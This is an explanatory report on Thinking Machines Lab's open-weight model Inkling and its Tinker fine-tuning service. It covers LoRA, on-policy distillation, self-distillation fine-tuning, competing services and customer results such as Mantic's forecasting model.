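# Inkling as a customizable model for enterprise fine-tuning

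## Open weights, fine-tuning and the company before Inkling

Inkling is a large AI model that Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco company, released on 15 July 2026. It accepts text, images and audio and produces text. Anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it. In its launch post, *Inkling* (2026), the company conceded that the model was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and offered it as a starting point that organizations could adapt to their own work. The value of that offer depends on how much a firm gains from adapting a model compared with paying for the strongest one.

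### How training makes a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as tokens, short pieces that are often a common word or part of a longer one, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The numbers inside the function that determine those probabilities are called weights, or parameters. Inkling has 975 billion of them. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them.

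Most of that adjustment usually happens in pretraining. The training program runs a passage through the model and checks the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The error for that token is −ln p, which is about 1.6 when p is 0.2 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to the next batch. The lab pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

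The model saved at the end of this stage is called a pretrained checkpoint. It has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of them help with prediction, but it only continues text. If it is given a customer's question, it may well produce more customer questions instead of an answer, because many web pages continue that way.

Turning the checkpoint into an assistant takes post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers, using the same error measure as in pretraining but usually counting only the answer's tokens. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because RL needs no example answers, it suits tasks that are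 easier to check than to demonstrate, such as writing code that must pass a test. For Inkling, the lab began with a short round of SFT on examples written by other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It spent most of its post-training compute on RL, with more than 30 million attempts.

For a customer, fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen data or rewards to suit it to a task. The methods are again SFT and RL, but a different party does the training, for a different purpose.

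Inkling is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which affects what all this costs. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called "experts". According to Thinking Machines Lab's model card, the technical summary that accompanies the download, a router sends each token to 6 of 256 experts, and 2 further experts process every token. Each token therefore uses only 41 billion of the model's 975 billion weights, or about 4%. The amount of calculation depends mostly on these active parameters, but the machine still has to hold all the weights in memory. The division into experts arises during training and seldom matches human subjects, so an insurer cannot extract an insurance expert and discard the rest.

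### Two meanings of "base model"

People who work with these models use "base model" for two different things, and Inkling is a base model in only one of them.

Strictly, a "base model" is a pretrained checkpoint. The hobbyist developer joelhenwang writes on the card for *OdinNext-138M-Base*, a small home-made model, that a base model "completes and continues text" and is not a chat model. Loosely, the term means any model that someone starts from, even a finished one. The developer and blogger Simon Willison used it loosely when he described Inkling as a strong base model for fine-tuning (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, also used it loosely when it listed the finished Inkling as the "Base model" for tbmod's *Inkling-mini-bf16*, a version of Inkling with layers and experts removed.

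Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* page uses "base" in both senses. "Base" is its category for raw pretrained models with no chat or instruction tuning, but the `base_model=` setting accepts any model on the list. The page lists Inkling under "Hybrid", meaning a post-trained model that can either reason at length before it answers or reply directly. Soon after the launch, a user of the lab's *Inkling* page on Hugging Face asked whether the company would also publish the "base model weights", which suggests that the pretrained checkpoint was not among the files.

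For most firms, starting from the post-trained Inkling rather than a pretrained checkpoint is no loss. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup*, an older guide, recommended a pretrained checkpoint only for research or for users running all of post-training themselves, and a post-trained model for specific tasks. But a firm that starts from the post-trained Inkling also inherits the lab's choices about tone, refusals and reasoning style, and may have to train against some of them.

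### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is one of three common ways to adapt a model to a job, and usually takes the most work. A home insurer, for example, might receive claims as free text and have to send each one to the right team. A customer writes, "Got back from holiday to two inches of water in the kitchen. The hose on the washing machine had split." In everyday English that is a flood, but this insurer uses "flood" only for water that comes in from outside. It classes a split hose as "escape of water", which has a different team and deductible.

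**Prompting** means writing instructions for the model. An employee lists and defines the categories, adds a few worked examples and has the software send all of it with every claim. This can be ready in an afternoon, and correcting the rule about hoses takes one sentence. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so it works only for rules that staff can put into words and the model reliably follows. Experienced claims handlers, for example, pass some files to the fraud team because of patterns that nobody has written down. Processing the instructions also costs money each time. Sending 3,000 tokens of rules with each of 10,000 claims a week adds 30 million tokens to those in the claims themselves. Prompting alone also could not reliably produce writing without the letter "e", which is why the lab chose it for a demonstration at the launch.

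In **retrieval** (in full, retrieval-augmented generation), a program looks up the customer's policy, the current page of the claims handbook and sometimes a few similar past cases, and adds them to the prompt before the model receives the claim. Suppose this customer's policy excludes water damage in a house left empty for more than thirty days. The model could not know about this exclusion from its training, and the length of the holiday now decides the claim. The model can use a new document the same day the insurer files it. The lab lists retrieval among Inkling's intended uses, and warns on the same card that the model's knowledge ends at its training cutoff. But retrieval does not improve the model's judgment. If the search returns last year's policy, the model will base its answer on it, and a model that handles borderline claims badly will often still do so with the right page in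 the prompt.

**Fine-tuning** changes the weights. The insurer might take 20,000 closed claims, each paired with the team that finally handled it, and run SFT until the model gives the handlers' answer from a one-line prompt. The model can also learn patterns that the handlers could not explain. With RL, the insurer would instead write a scoring rule, which might give a point for choosing the right team and a heavy penalty for clearing a claim that later proved fraudulent.

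Fine-tuning is poorly suited to facts that change. Training is an unreliable way to store one customer's policy terms, and they are hard to remove afterwards. If the insurer splits "escape of water" into two categories next spring, it needs new examples and another training run. The model will also copy any mistakes the handlers made in those 20,000 decisions. Narrow training can weaken abilities that the examples don't exercise, so someone has to test the model on claims kept out of the training set and on other work.

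Fine-tuning, retrieval and prompting work well together. An insurer could fine-tune for its handlers' habits, retrieve the policy and put this week's exceptions in the prompt. It makes sense to try prompting first, partly because the labeled claims used to test the prompt can later be used to test whether fine-tuning improved on it. The lab argues that even the best general models handle many real problems poorly, and that fine-tuning on an organization's specialized knowledge closes the gap. The lab earns its money from fine-tuning, so this argument needs evidence from actual cases.

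### What open weights allow, and what they leave out

A firm can prompt a closed model, which stays on its owner's servers, and give it retrieved documents. It can fine-tune the model only if the owner sells that service, and the tuned copy normally stays with the owner too. With an open-weight model, the firm can hold its own copy. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, this lets organizations fine-tune on their proprietary data and deploy the result on infrastructure they control, with more flexibility over hosting and costs than most closed models give. If the insurer runs the model in-house, claims full of names, addresses and medical details need not leave the company. That advantage shrinks if it rents servers, which is tempting with a model of Inkling's size.

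Having a model's weights also protects users if a provider withdraws the model. On 12 July 2026 the lab retired Kimi K2.5 from Tinker, its paid fine-tuning service, but anyone with the hardware can still run it elsewhere because its weights are public. When the owner of a closed model switches it off, customers have to move. Access to the weights is also necessary for cutting whole layers out of the network, as tbmod did.

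A firm cannot tell from open weights how a model was made. In *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, Ghaffary (2026) explained that an "open-weight" model is free to download and adapt, but that its training data and source code stay hidden. The software needed to run Inkling is public, but the training data is not, and nobody can work out what it was from the weights.

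Thinking Machines Lab officially describes that data in its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a form for the European market. The lab reports sizes in broad ranges, such as more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The form asks for the most relevant internet domains, but the lab lists subject areas instead, such as "academic" and "code-related". It confirms that it licensed text and images from rights holders but doesn't name them. It states definitively that it used no data from users of the model or its other services, which is useful for business customers to know. Willison thought the model card was much shorter than US labs usually provide, and found "almost nothing of interest" in a separate, even shorter note on the training data.

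So the insurer cannot find out how much insurance text Inkling was trained on, or whose copyrighted work was included. It would learn little more by choosing a closed model. The law firm Goodwin (2026) examined what OpenAI and Anthropic published under California's new training-data law and found similarly general statements. OpenAI disclosed only that its datasets include data that may be under copyright and data in the public domain. With either kind of model, a firm has to rely on its own tests.

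### Thinking Machines Lab up to the spring of 2026

Mira Murati was chief technology officer of OpenAI until September 2024 and unveiled her new company, Thinking Machines Lab, on 18 February 2025. *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup* (Goldman, 2025) reported that its mission was to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable, and generally capable", so customization was part of the plan seventeen months before Inkling. The company also wanted to build "multimodal systems that work with people collaboratively" (Axios, *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup*, 2025), while other startups by former OpenAI executives concentrated on making AI more powerful than humans. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, became chief scientist, and Barret Zoph became chief technology officer. Goldman counted at least seven former OpenAI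 employees among the 29 staff, but a Reuters story in Business Standard, *Ex-OpenAI tech chief launches AI startup, hires staff from ChatGPT maker* (2025), said they made up roughly two-thirds.

In July 2025 the company announced that it had raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b* lists Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, ServiceNow, Accel and Jane Street among the other investors. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*, called the amount a record for a seed round, which is a startup's first large sale of shares. The company released Tinker, its first product, in October.

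Then senior people began to leave. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, went to Meta in late 2025, and by September 2026 he was leaving Meta too (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). In January 2026 OpenAI hired back two more co-founders, Zoph and Luke Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz of the founding team. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, reported conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati reportedly told staff that the lab had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote that Murati fired Zoph two days after hearing that he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the lab's employees told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else, and that frustration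 inside the lab over the direction of its products had since been resolved.

Nvidia, already a shareholder, increased its stake that spring. In a joint announcement with the lab, it described a "significant investment" and a multiyear plan to install at least one gigawatt of its coming Vera Rubin systems, for training the lab's models and for "platforms delivering customizable AI at scale". Nvidia did not disclose the terms. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (10 March 2026) compares a gigawatt to the power needs of about 750,000 homes. The Vera Rubin systems are not due until early 2027, and the lab trained Inkling on an earlier Nvidia generation, the GB300.

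## Tinker, the lab's fine-tuning service, from October 2025

Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, a service for customizing other companies' models, as a private beta on 1 October 2025, nine months before it released a model of its own. According to Crouse's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* (2025), access was free at first, with usage-based pricing due within weeks. The lab later added Inkling to Tinker, where it is fine-tuned with the service's existing methods and under its existing limits.

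### Who does what

Fine-tuning a large model requires a cluster of GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic), which Thinking Machines Lab runs for Tinker customers. According to the lab's *Tinker* documentation, the customer writes a short Python program that runs on an ordinary computer and specifies the training examples, the loss (the number that training reduces) and the order of the steps. The lab's servers hold the model, spread the calculation over many GPUs and recover when one fails. To move from a small model to a very large one, the customer changes one string in the program.

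Customers still have to send their training examples to those servers. An insurer that plans to run its finished model in-house would still send its claims to the lab during training. Thinking Machines Lab promised in *One Year of Tinker* (2026) that it never trains on customers' content.

Four calls connect the customer's program to the service:

- `sample` generates answers from the model.
- `forward_backward` runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the loss. It also computes the gradient, which tells how the loss would change if each trainable weight rose slightly.
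- `optim_step` uses the gradient to change the weights.
- `save_state` stores the weights and the optimizer's records, so that training can resume later.

For a supervised step, the home insurer from the earlier example would write something like this:

```
batch = 128 closed claims, each with the team that handled it
forward_backward(batch, loss = cross_entropy)
optim_step(learning_rate = 0.0001)
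save_state("claims-050")      # every 50 steps or so
```

Cross-entropy is the −ln p error from pretraining, and the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. `forward_backward` adds up gradients without changing the weights, so the insurer can call it on two batches of 64 claims before one `optim_step` and get the effect of one batch of 128.

A reinforcement learning step also needs `sample`, to collect the model's own answers:

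```
sampler = snapshot of the current weights
for each claim in the batch:
    answers    = sample(sampler, claim, 4 times)
    scores     = insurer_rule(answers)
    advantages = scores - average(scores)
forward_backward(answers, advantages, loss = importance_sampling)
optim_step(learning_rate = 0.0001)
save_state("fraud-050")       # every 50 steps or so
```

Suppose two of the four answers to a claim earn 1 point and two earn nothing. The average is 0.5, so the answers that scored get an advantage of +0.5 and the others get −0.5. If all four answers earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the claim has no effect on training. The importance-sampling loss multiplies each token's advantage by p_learner/p_sampler, the token's probability under the weights in training divided by its probability under the snapshot. This ratio corrects for the small differences between the two.

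Customers can also replace these standard losses with their own. Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient* reference describes a variant of `forward_backward` that returns the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens to the customer's machine, where the customer's function computes the loss from them. But the service does not expose the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, so methods that need all of them have to use only those of the few most likely tokens.

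### Low-rank adaptation

Tinker fine-tunes models only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, large tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning of a matrix W with d rows and k columns can change all d·k numbers in it. LoRA keeps W fixed and replaces it in the calculation with

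W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so BA has the same shape as W. The customer chooses the rank r, usually a small number. The constant α sets the adapter's strength. Training adjusts only A and B, which together hold r(d + k) numbers. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 32:

- full fine-tuning trains 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers
- LoRA trains 32 × (4096 + 4096) = 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many

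The saving comes from restricting how training can change the matrix. BA is a sum of r simple patterns (32 at rank 32), each of which detects one feature of the input and adds one fixed direction to the output. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original until the first update.

LoRA also reduces the arithmetic, though by much less. For an N × N matrix W, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to run the model, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers and N² to work out the change to W. LoRA avoids the last N² and adds 6Nr for the adapter. With N = 4096 and r = 32, it needs about 68% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

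The memory saving matters more for a service with many customers. At two bytes per number, the matrix in the example takes 32 megabytes and its adapter half a megabyte. Fully tuned copies of this one matrix for a hundred customers would take 3,200 megabytes. With LoRA, the server holds one W and a hundred adapters, which take about 82 megabytes. When requests from several customers arrive together, the server can multiply all of them by the shared W and then add the output of each customer's BA. According to The Decoder, the company expected at launch that sharing hardware this way would lower costs.

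A customer can download its adapter and run it elsewhere, but the adapter works only with the model it was made for. A customer that wants to move to a newer model has to train a new adapter.

### How LoRA compares with full fine-tuning

Evidence on LoRA's quality was mixed before Tinker, as the review in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the method, matched or beat full fine-tuning on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with ranks of 1 to 8. Biderman and colleagues later found that ranks of 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics with Llama-2-7B. Rank 256 matched full fine-tuning for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining.

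John Schulman and colleagues looked for the conditions that separate such results in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025). They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and compared each with full fine-tuning. They also searched for the best learning rate in every setting, which a fair comparison requires because LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

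In the supervised runs, on one instruction dataset and one reasoning dataset, high-rank LoRA reduced the loss as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters did too until they ran out of capacity, after which they learned more slowly. LoRA also performed worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, and raising the rank did not help, although both methods did best with small batches. Many earlier projects had put adapters only on the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. In Schulman's tests, this worked clearly worse than putting them on the layers that hold most of the weights, even with about the same number of trainable parameters.

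In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The lab had predicted this by roughly estimating how much information the training provides. Each attempt yields one score, which carries about one bit, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provides at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3 million trainable parameters. Supervised examples carry far more information, around one bit per token.

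By this reasoning, LoRA should suit the insurer well. University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* cites a rule of thumb from Tinker's documentation that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as the training data has answer tokens. If each of 20,000 claims has a five-token team name as its answer, the total is 100,000 tokens. The adapter for a single matrix in the example above has more parameters than that, and a model has hundreds of matrices. An insurer training on millions of pages of correspondence could easily have more answer tokens than the adapter has parameters.

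All of that work dates from 2025 and used models that are now old, but later tests support much of it. Baseten (2025), a model-hosting company, fine-tuned a model to write clinical notes and found that LoRA at rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning at every dataset size it tried. Ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples, each with about 1,000 tokens of output. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), an April review, describes LoRA as surprisingly competitive in reinforcement learning. In *SRPO* (2026), a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the full fine-tuning score on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, using about a third of the memory.

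One result casts doubt on the claim that reinforcement learning needs almost no capacity. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), language models graded answers against written criteria, and the grades served as rewards. With full fine-tuning, better graders raised the trained model's score from 0.296 to 0.330. With LoRA at rank 32, Tinker's default, the score stayed at 0.295 with every grader. The researchers suspected that the adapter's capacity was the limit. A firm that scores open-ended writing this way should probably test a higher rank before it pays for better graders.

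An adapter may not use all the capacity that a higher rank provides, though. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) found that trained adapters, especially high-rank ones, used far less than their configured rank. LoRA often trailed full fine-tuning when the data mixed several domains or arrived in successive rounds.

Even when the resulting models score the same, LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different structures, as Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) showed in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. The difference can favor LoRA. In the reinforcement learning runs of *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about one-seventh as much as full fine-tuning did, and full fine-tuning also caused the worst loss of existing abilities in that work.

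### On-policy distillation

*On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), the lab's other main study from Tinker's first month, dealt with a weakness of reinforcement learning. A score at the end of a long answer does not identify which step went wrong. Supervised examples give feedback on every token, but they follow the path of a stronger model or an expert, so a weaker model that makes an early mistake soon reaches situations the examples don't cover.

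On-policy distillation combines the two. The student, the model in training, writes its own answer. A stronger teacher model then reads that answer and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. The reward for a token is

ln p_teacher − ln p_student

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the reward is about −4.1, compared with about −0.2 if the teacher would have given it 0.5. Averaged over the student's own answers, the negative of this reward is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. The method requires a small change to the reinforcement learning loop on Tinker, replacing the scoring rule with the teacher's probabilities.

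Kevin Lu and colleagues at the lab tested on-policy distillation on Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained checkpoint. Supervised training on 400,000 worked solutions brought the model to 60% on AIME'24, and about 150 steps of distillation then raised it to 70%. Extrapolating from a trend, the lab estimated that supervised training alone would have needed 2 million solutions to reach 70%. By that estimate, distillation used 9 times less computation if the solutions already existed and about 30 times less if the teacher had to write them. These savings are uncertain because the lab never ran the longer training. But the Qwen team had earlier reported a similar advantage over reinforcement learning, with distillation reaching 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours and reinforcement learning reaching 67.6% after 17,920.

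LoRA at rank 32 also trailed full fine-tuning, by 13% after the large supervised stage and by 6% after distillation.

In a second experiment, closer to what a company might want, the lab trained Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model, on the lab's internal documents. It then tested what the model knew about them and how well the model still followed instructions.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Questions about company documents | Following instructions |
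|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% general chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mix, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone nearly halved the model's ability to follow instructions. Distillation restored most of that ability, and the lab needed no stronger model because the original Qwen3-8B served as the teacher. When the lab used LoRA for the document training, the model learned less and still lost some of its earlier behavior. Tinker's customers may face the same problem, since they can only use LoRA. Even the best version got more than half of the questions about the documents wrong, so a firm that mainly wants answers from its files should start with retrieval.

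On-policy distillation has since become common among model developers. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with it. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) adds Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which learned from more than ten specialized teacher models.

Researchers have also found conditions in which on-policy distillation fails. Experiments in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* suggest that a high-scoring teacher helps only if it reasons in a way compatible with the student's and offers abilities the student has not already met in training. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3 and Phi-4 models only on competition problems that the models were failing, and accuracy fell in all eight configurations. The same procedure raised accuracy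 by 4.6 points when the training problems were not concentrated on failures. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the method also mostly made the student more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. If a model almost never gets a task right, a firm will probably need worked examples or a stronger starting model.

It is also less clear than in 2025 that the method works because it trains on the student's own answers. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) varied the source of the answers separately from the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL, which weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, performed well whether or not the student generated the answers. Reverse KL, which the lab chose, depended much more on using the student's answers. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate.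 *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues) found that reverse KL makes a model's answers less varied and gives unstable training signals when the teacher's predictions are uncertain.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Many firms have neither a stronger teacher nor a reliable scoring rule, but they have records of good work. In January 2026, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues proposed a way to use such records without the forgetting that ordinary SFT causes, in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses one model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question, while the teacher's prompt also includes an expert's answer. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities toward the teacher's.

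The researchers, from MIT and ETH Zurich, tested SDFT mostly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* product page, the service helped them prototype ideas quickly. On a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, the model scored 42.9% before fine-tuning, 63.2% after SFT and 70.6% after SDFT. Its average on six tests of abilities it already had fell from 65.5% to 56.0% after SFT, but only to 65.4% after SDFT.

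Two other results bear on business use. In the first test, the researchers trained the model on articles about natural disasters that happened after its training cutoff. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly with SDFT and 80% with SFT. SDFT's score was two points below the 91% achieved by retrieval that always supplied the right article. In the second test, they trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons before it answers, on medical data that contained answers without reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its reasoning, while SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%. The insurer's closed claims are similar to this medical data because they record which team took the case but seldom why.

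SDFT took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. It did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned too little from the example in its prompt. It beat SFT by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion.

Thinking Machines Lab added SDFT to its published recipes and highlighted the 7.4-point gain on tool use in its anniversary post. The lab's own tests, reported in *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, found a smaller gain. With the original researchers' code and the same Qwen model, SFT scored 66% on tool use and versions of SDFT scored 67% to 69%. All these scores are multiples of 1/97, which suggests that the test had 97 questions, in which case the gap is one to three questions. The small gap fits the theory in *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), which predicts little difference between self-distillation and SFT on a single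 task.

SDFT's protection against forgetting held up better. The lab trained the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on tool use and then tested it on science. SFT lowered science accuracy by 9 to 17 points, depending on the learning rate, while the change with SDFT ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 7. But when the lab went on to train the same models on science, they kept all of their tool-use skill with SFT at a well-chosen learning rate and 94% with SDFT. The lab recommends SDFT when the model must keep its existing abilities, and SFT with a cautious learning rate when the new task matters most. It also warns that SDFT is likely to work poorly on recent Qwen models with long reasoning unless the customer regenerates the example answers for them.

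### From private beta to enterprise service

Tinker's first users were mostly researchers who knew how to train models but did not want to manage GPUs. At launch it offered 14 text-only models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* announcement of 12 December 2025 ended the waitlist and opened sign-up to everyone. It also added Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, and two Qwen models that accept images. Customers could now query a model during training through the same interface as OpenAI's models, so software built for OpenAI's models could test it with few changes.

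By the anniversary post of 15 October 2026, the lab had added more than 20 models with 4 billion to a trillion parameters, including versions of Nemotron, GLM, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and its own Inkling. Inkling brought audio to the service in July. The lab has also removed models besides Kimi K2.5. By June 2026 it had retired both Qwen3 models named in its distillation study and rewritten the recipe for a newer pair. Customers who want to keep improving a model for years have to plan for such removals or be ready to continue the training elsewhere.

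For people with less experience of training, Thinking Machines Lab built up a free collection of code, the *Tinker Cookbook*. It includes more than 15 complete recipes for tasks such as tool use, forecasting and grading against written criteria, more than 20 standard tests, and tools to merge an adapter into the original weights and export the result. A firm still needs someone who can program and judge whether a training run has worked.

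The lab says that as companies became a larger part of its business, their demands led it to focus on speed, security and running finished models. An organization can now divide its account into projects and limit employees to the data and training runs of their own project. Administrators can use the company's existing login system, set permissions by role and retrieve an audit log of who did what. Private network connections keep traffic off the public internet. Our insurer would need most of these features before its security staff let claims files leave its own systems, though a research team could do without nearly all of them.

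### Rival services in 2026

Fireworks AI, which also hosts open-weight models, now sells the closest equivalent to Tinker. Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence* announced the general release of a Training API in which customers write their own training loop and Fireworks runs the GPUs. Its shared, pay-per-token option trains LoRA adapters, as Tinker does. Customers who reserve dedicated hardware can also train all of a model's weights, which Tinker does not allow, but they have to arrange this with Fireworks first. Full training would help most with very large or mixed datasets, where LoRA performs worse than full training. Fireworks also sends engineers to work with customers.

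The large cloud companies do more of the work for the customer. In February, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, extended its automated service for reinforcement fine-tuning to GPT-OSS and Qwen models. AWS aims it at developers without deep machine-learning expertise or large labeled datasets. Microsoft (2026) offered reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini in April, with a choice of OpenAI models to grade the answers. Services like these suit a team that has a clear scoring rule and doesn't want to write a training loop. A team that wanted to try on-policy distillation or SDFT would need the control that Tinker and Fireworks give.

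OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide states that the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer accepts new users. A notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* gives active customers until 6 January 2027 to start training jobs. Their tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base models. Tinker's customers, by contrast, can take their adapters elsewhere when the lab retires a model. After OpenAI's decision, the software company Tessl noted that fine-tuning of closed models was still available from Google for Gemini and from Amazon for Anthropic's Claude.

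Tinker's interface is also used outside the lab. Fireworks AI advertises its shared service as "Tinker compatible", and its documentation uses the lab's `tinker` package in sample code. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* lets a firm run the same kind of training program on a Twinkle server instead of the lab's. A customer that has written its training loop for Tinker can therefore change suppliers without rewriting it from scratch, as long as the new supplier supports the model and the calls it uses.

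## What organizations achieved with fine-tuned models

In its October 2026 anniversary post, Thinking Machines Lab wrote that business customers had used Tinker to train models "that beat frontier LLMs at their tasks". Frontier LLMs are the strongest general language models of the day. The lab said results had been published in financial judgment, hardware design, search agents, specialized coding, audio analysis and predictions. The detailed accounts of forecasting, finance and database queries all concern models other than Inkling, so they are evidence about fine-tuning in general.

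The published cases also come from the lab and its customers. Firms have little reason to write about failed training runs, and the lab has no reason to promote them. The cases can therefore show that a fine-tuned model sometimes beats the strongest general one, but not how often fine-tuning succeeds.

### Forecasting world events

Mantic builds AI systems that forecast events in politics, business and technology, where there is often too little data for ordinary statistics. Search agents first collect information on a question. A language model then reads this information, reasons about it and gives a probability. Mantic had always used off-the-shelf models for the second step. In March 2026, Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and colleagues at Mantic described replacing them with a model they had fine-tuned on Tinker, in a guest post for Thinking Machines Lab titled *Training LLMs to Predict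 World Events*.

They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" The outcomes were already known, so a program could score every forecast. The more probability the model assigned to the outcome that occurred, the higher its reward.

The exact formula for such a reward matters. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the reward is simply the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecast of 70% then earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% earns 0.70. Training would teach the model to exaggerate. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating its real estimate. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).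 Lower is better, so the reward is the negative of the score. For the same event, the average Brier scores are:

- forecast of 70%: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21
- forecast of 100%: 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0 − 1)² = 0.30

Mantic tested the model on yes-or-no questions from a contest for AI systems that the forecasting site Metaculus held in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus uses a different proper scoring rule, 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. Answering 50% every time scores 0, and giving the actual outcome 100% every time scores 100. Answering every question with 18.8%, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous quarter's contest, would have scored 22.3.

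Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss-120b's forecasting score from 38.6 to 45.8, which Mantic calls marginally better than the frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The probability the model typically gave to the outcome that occurred rose from about 65% to about 69%. That is a useful gain for a forecasting company, but the model only matched general models that anyone could pay to use.

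The research step contributed more than the training did. When Mantic trained the model without search results and forecasting tools, the model never reached the score that the untrained model achieved with them. Mantic also had its best tournament result before it fine-tuned anything. In the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup, its system used an off-the-shelf model and beat the community's combined forecast and most of the professional forecasters. A firm that wants to copy Mantic should probably build the search system first.

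The fine-tuned model may be most useful when its forecasts are averaged with those of other models. An average is usually more accurate than a single forecast if the models make different errors, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that combining them helped little. The best mix of five forecasts had two from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Mantic seems to have chosen this mix using the same questions it used for scoring, so the mix would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

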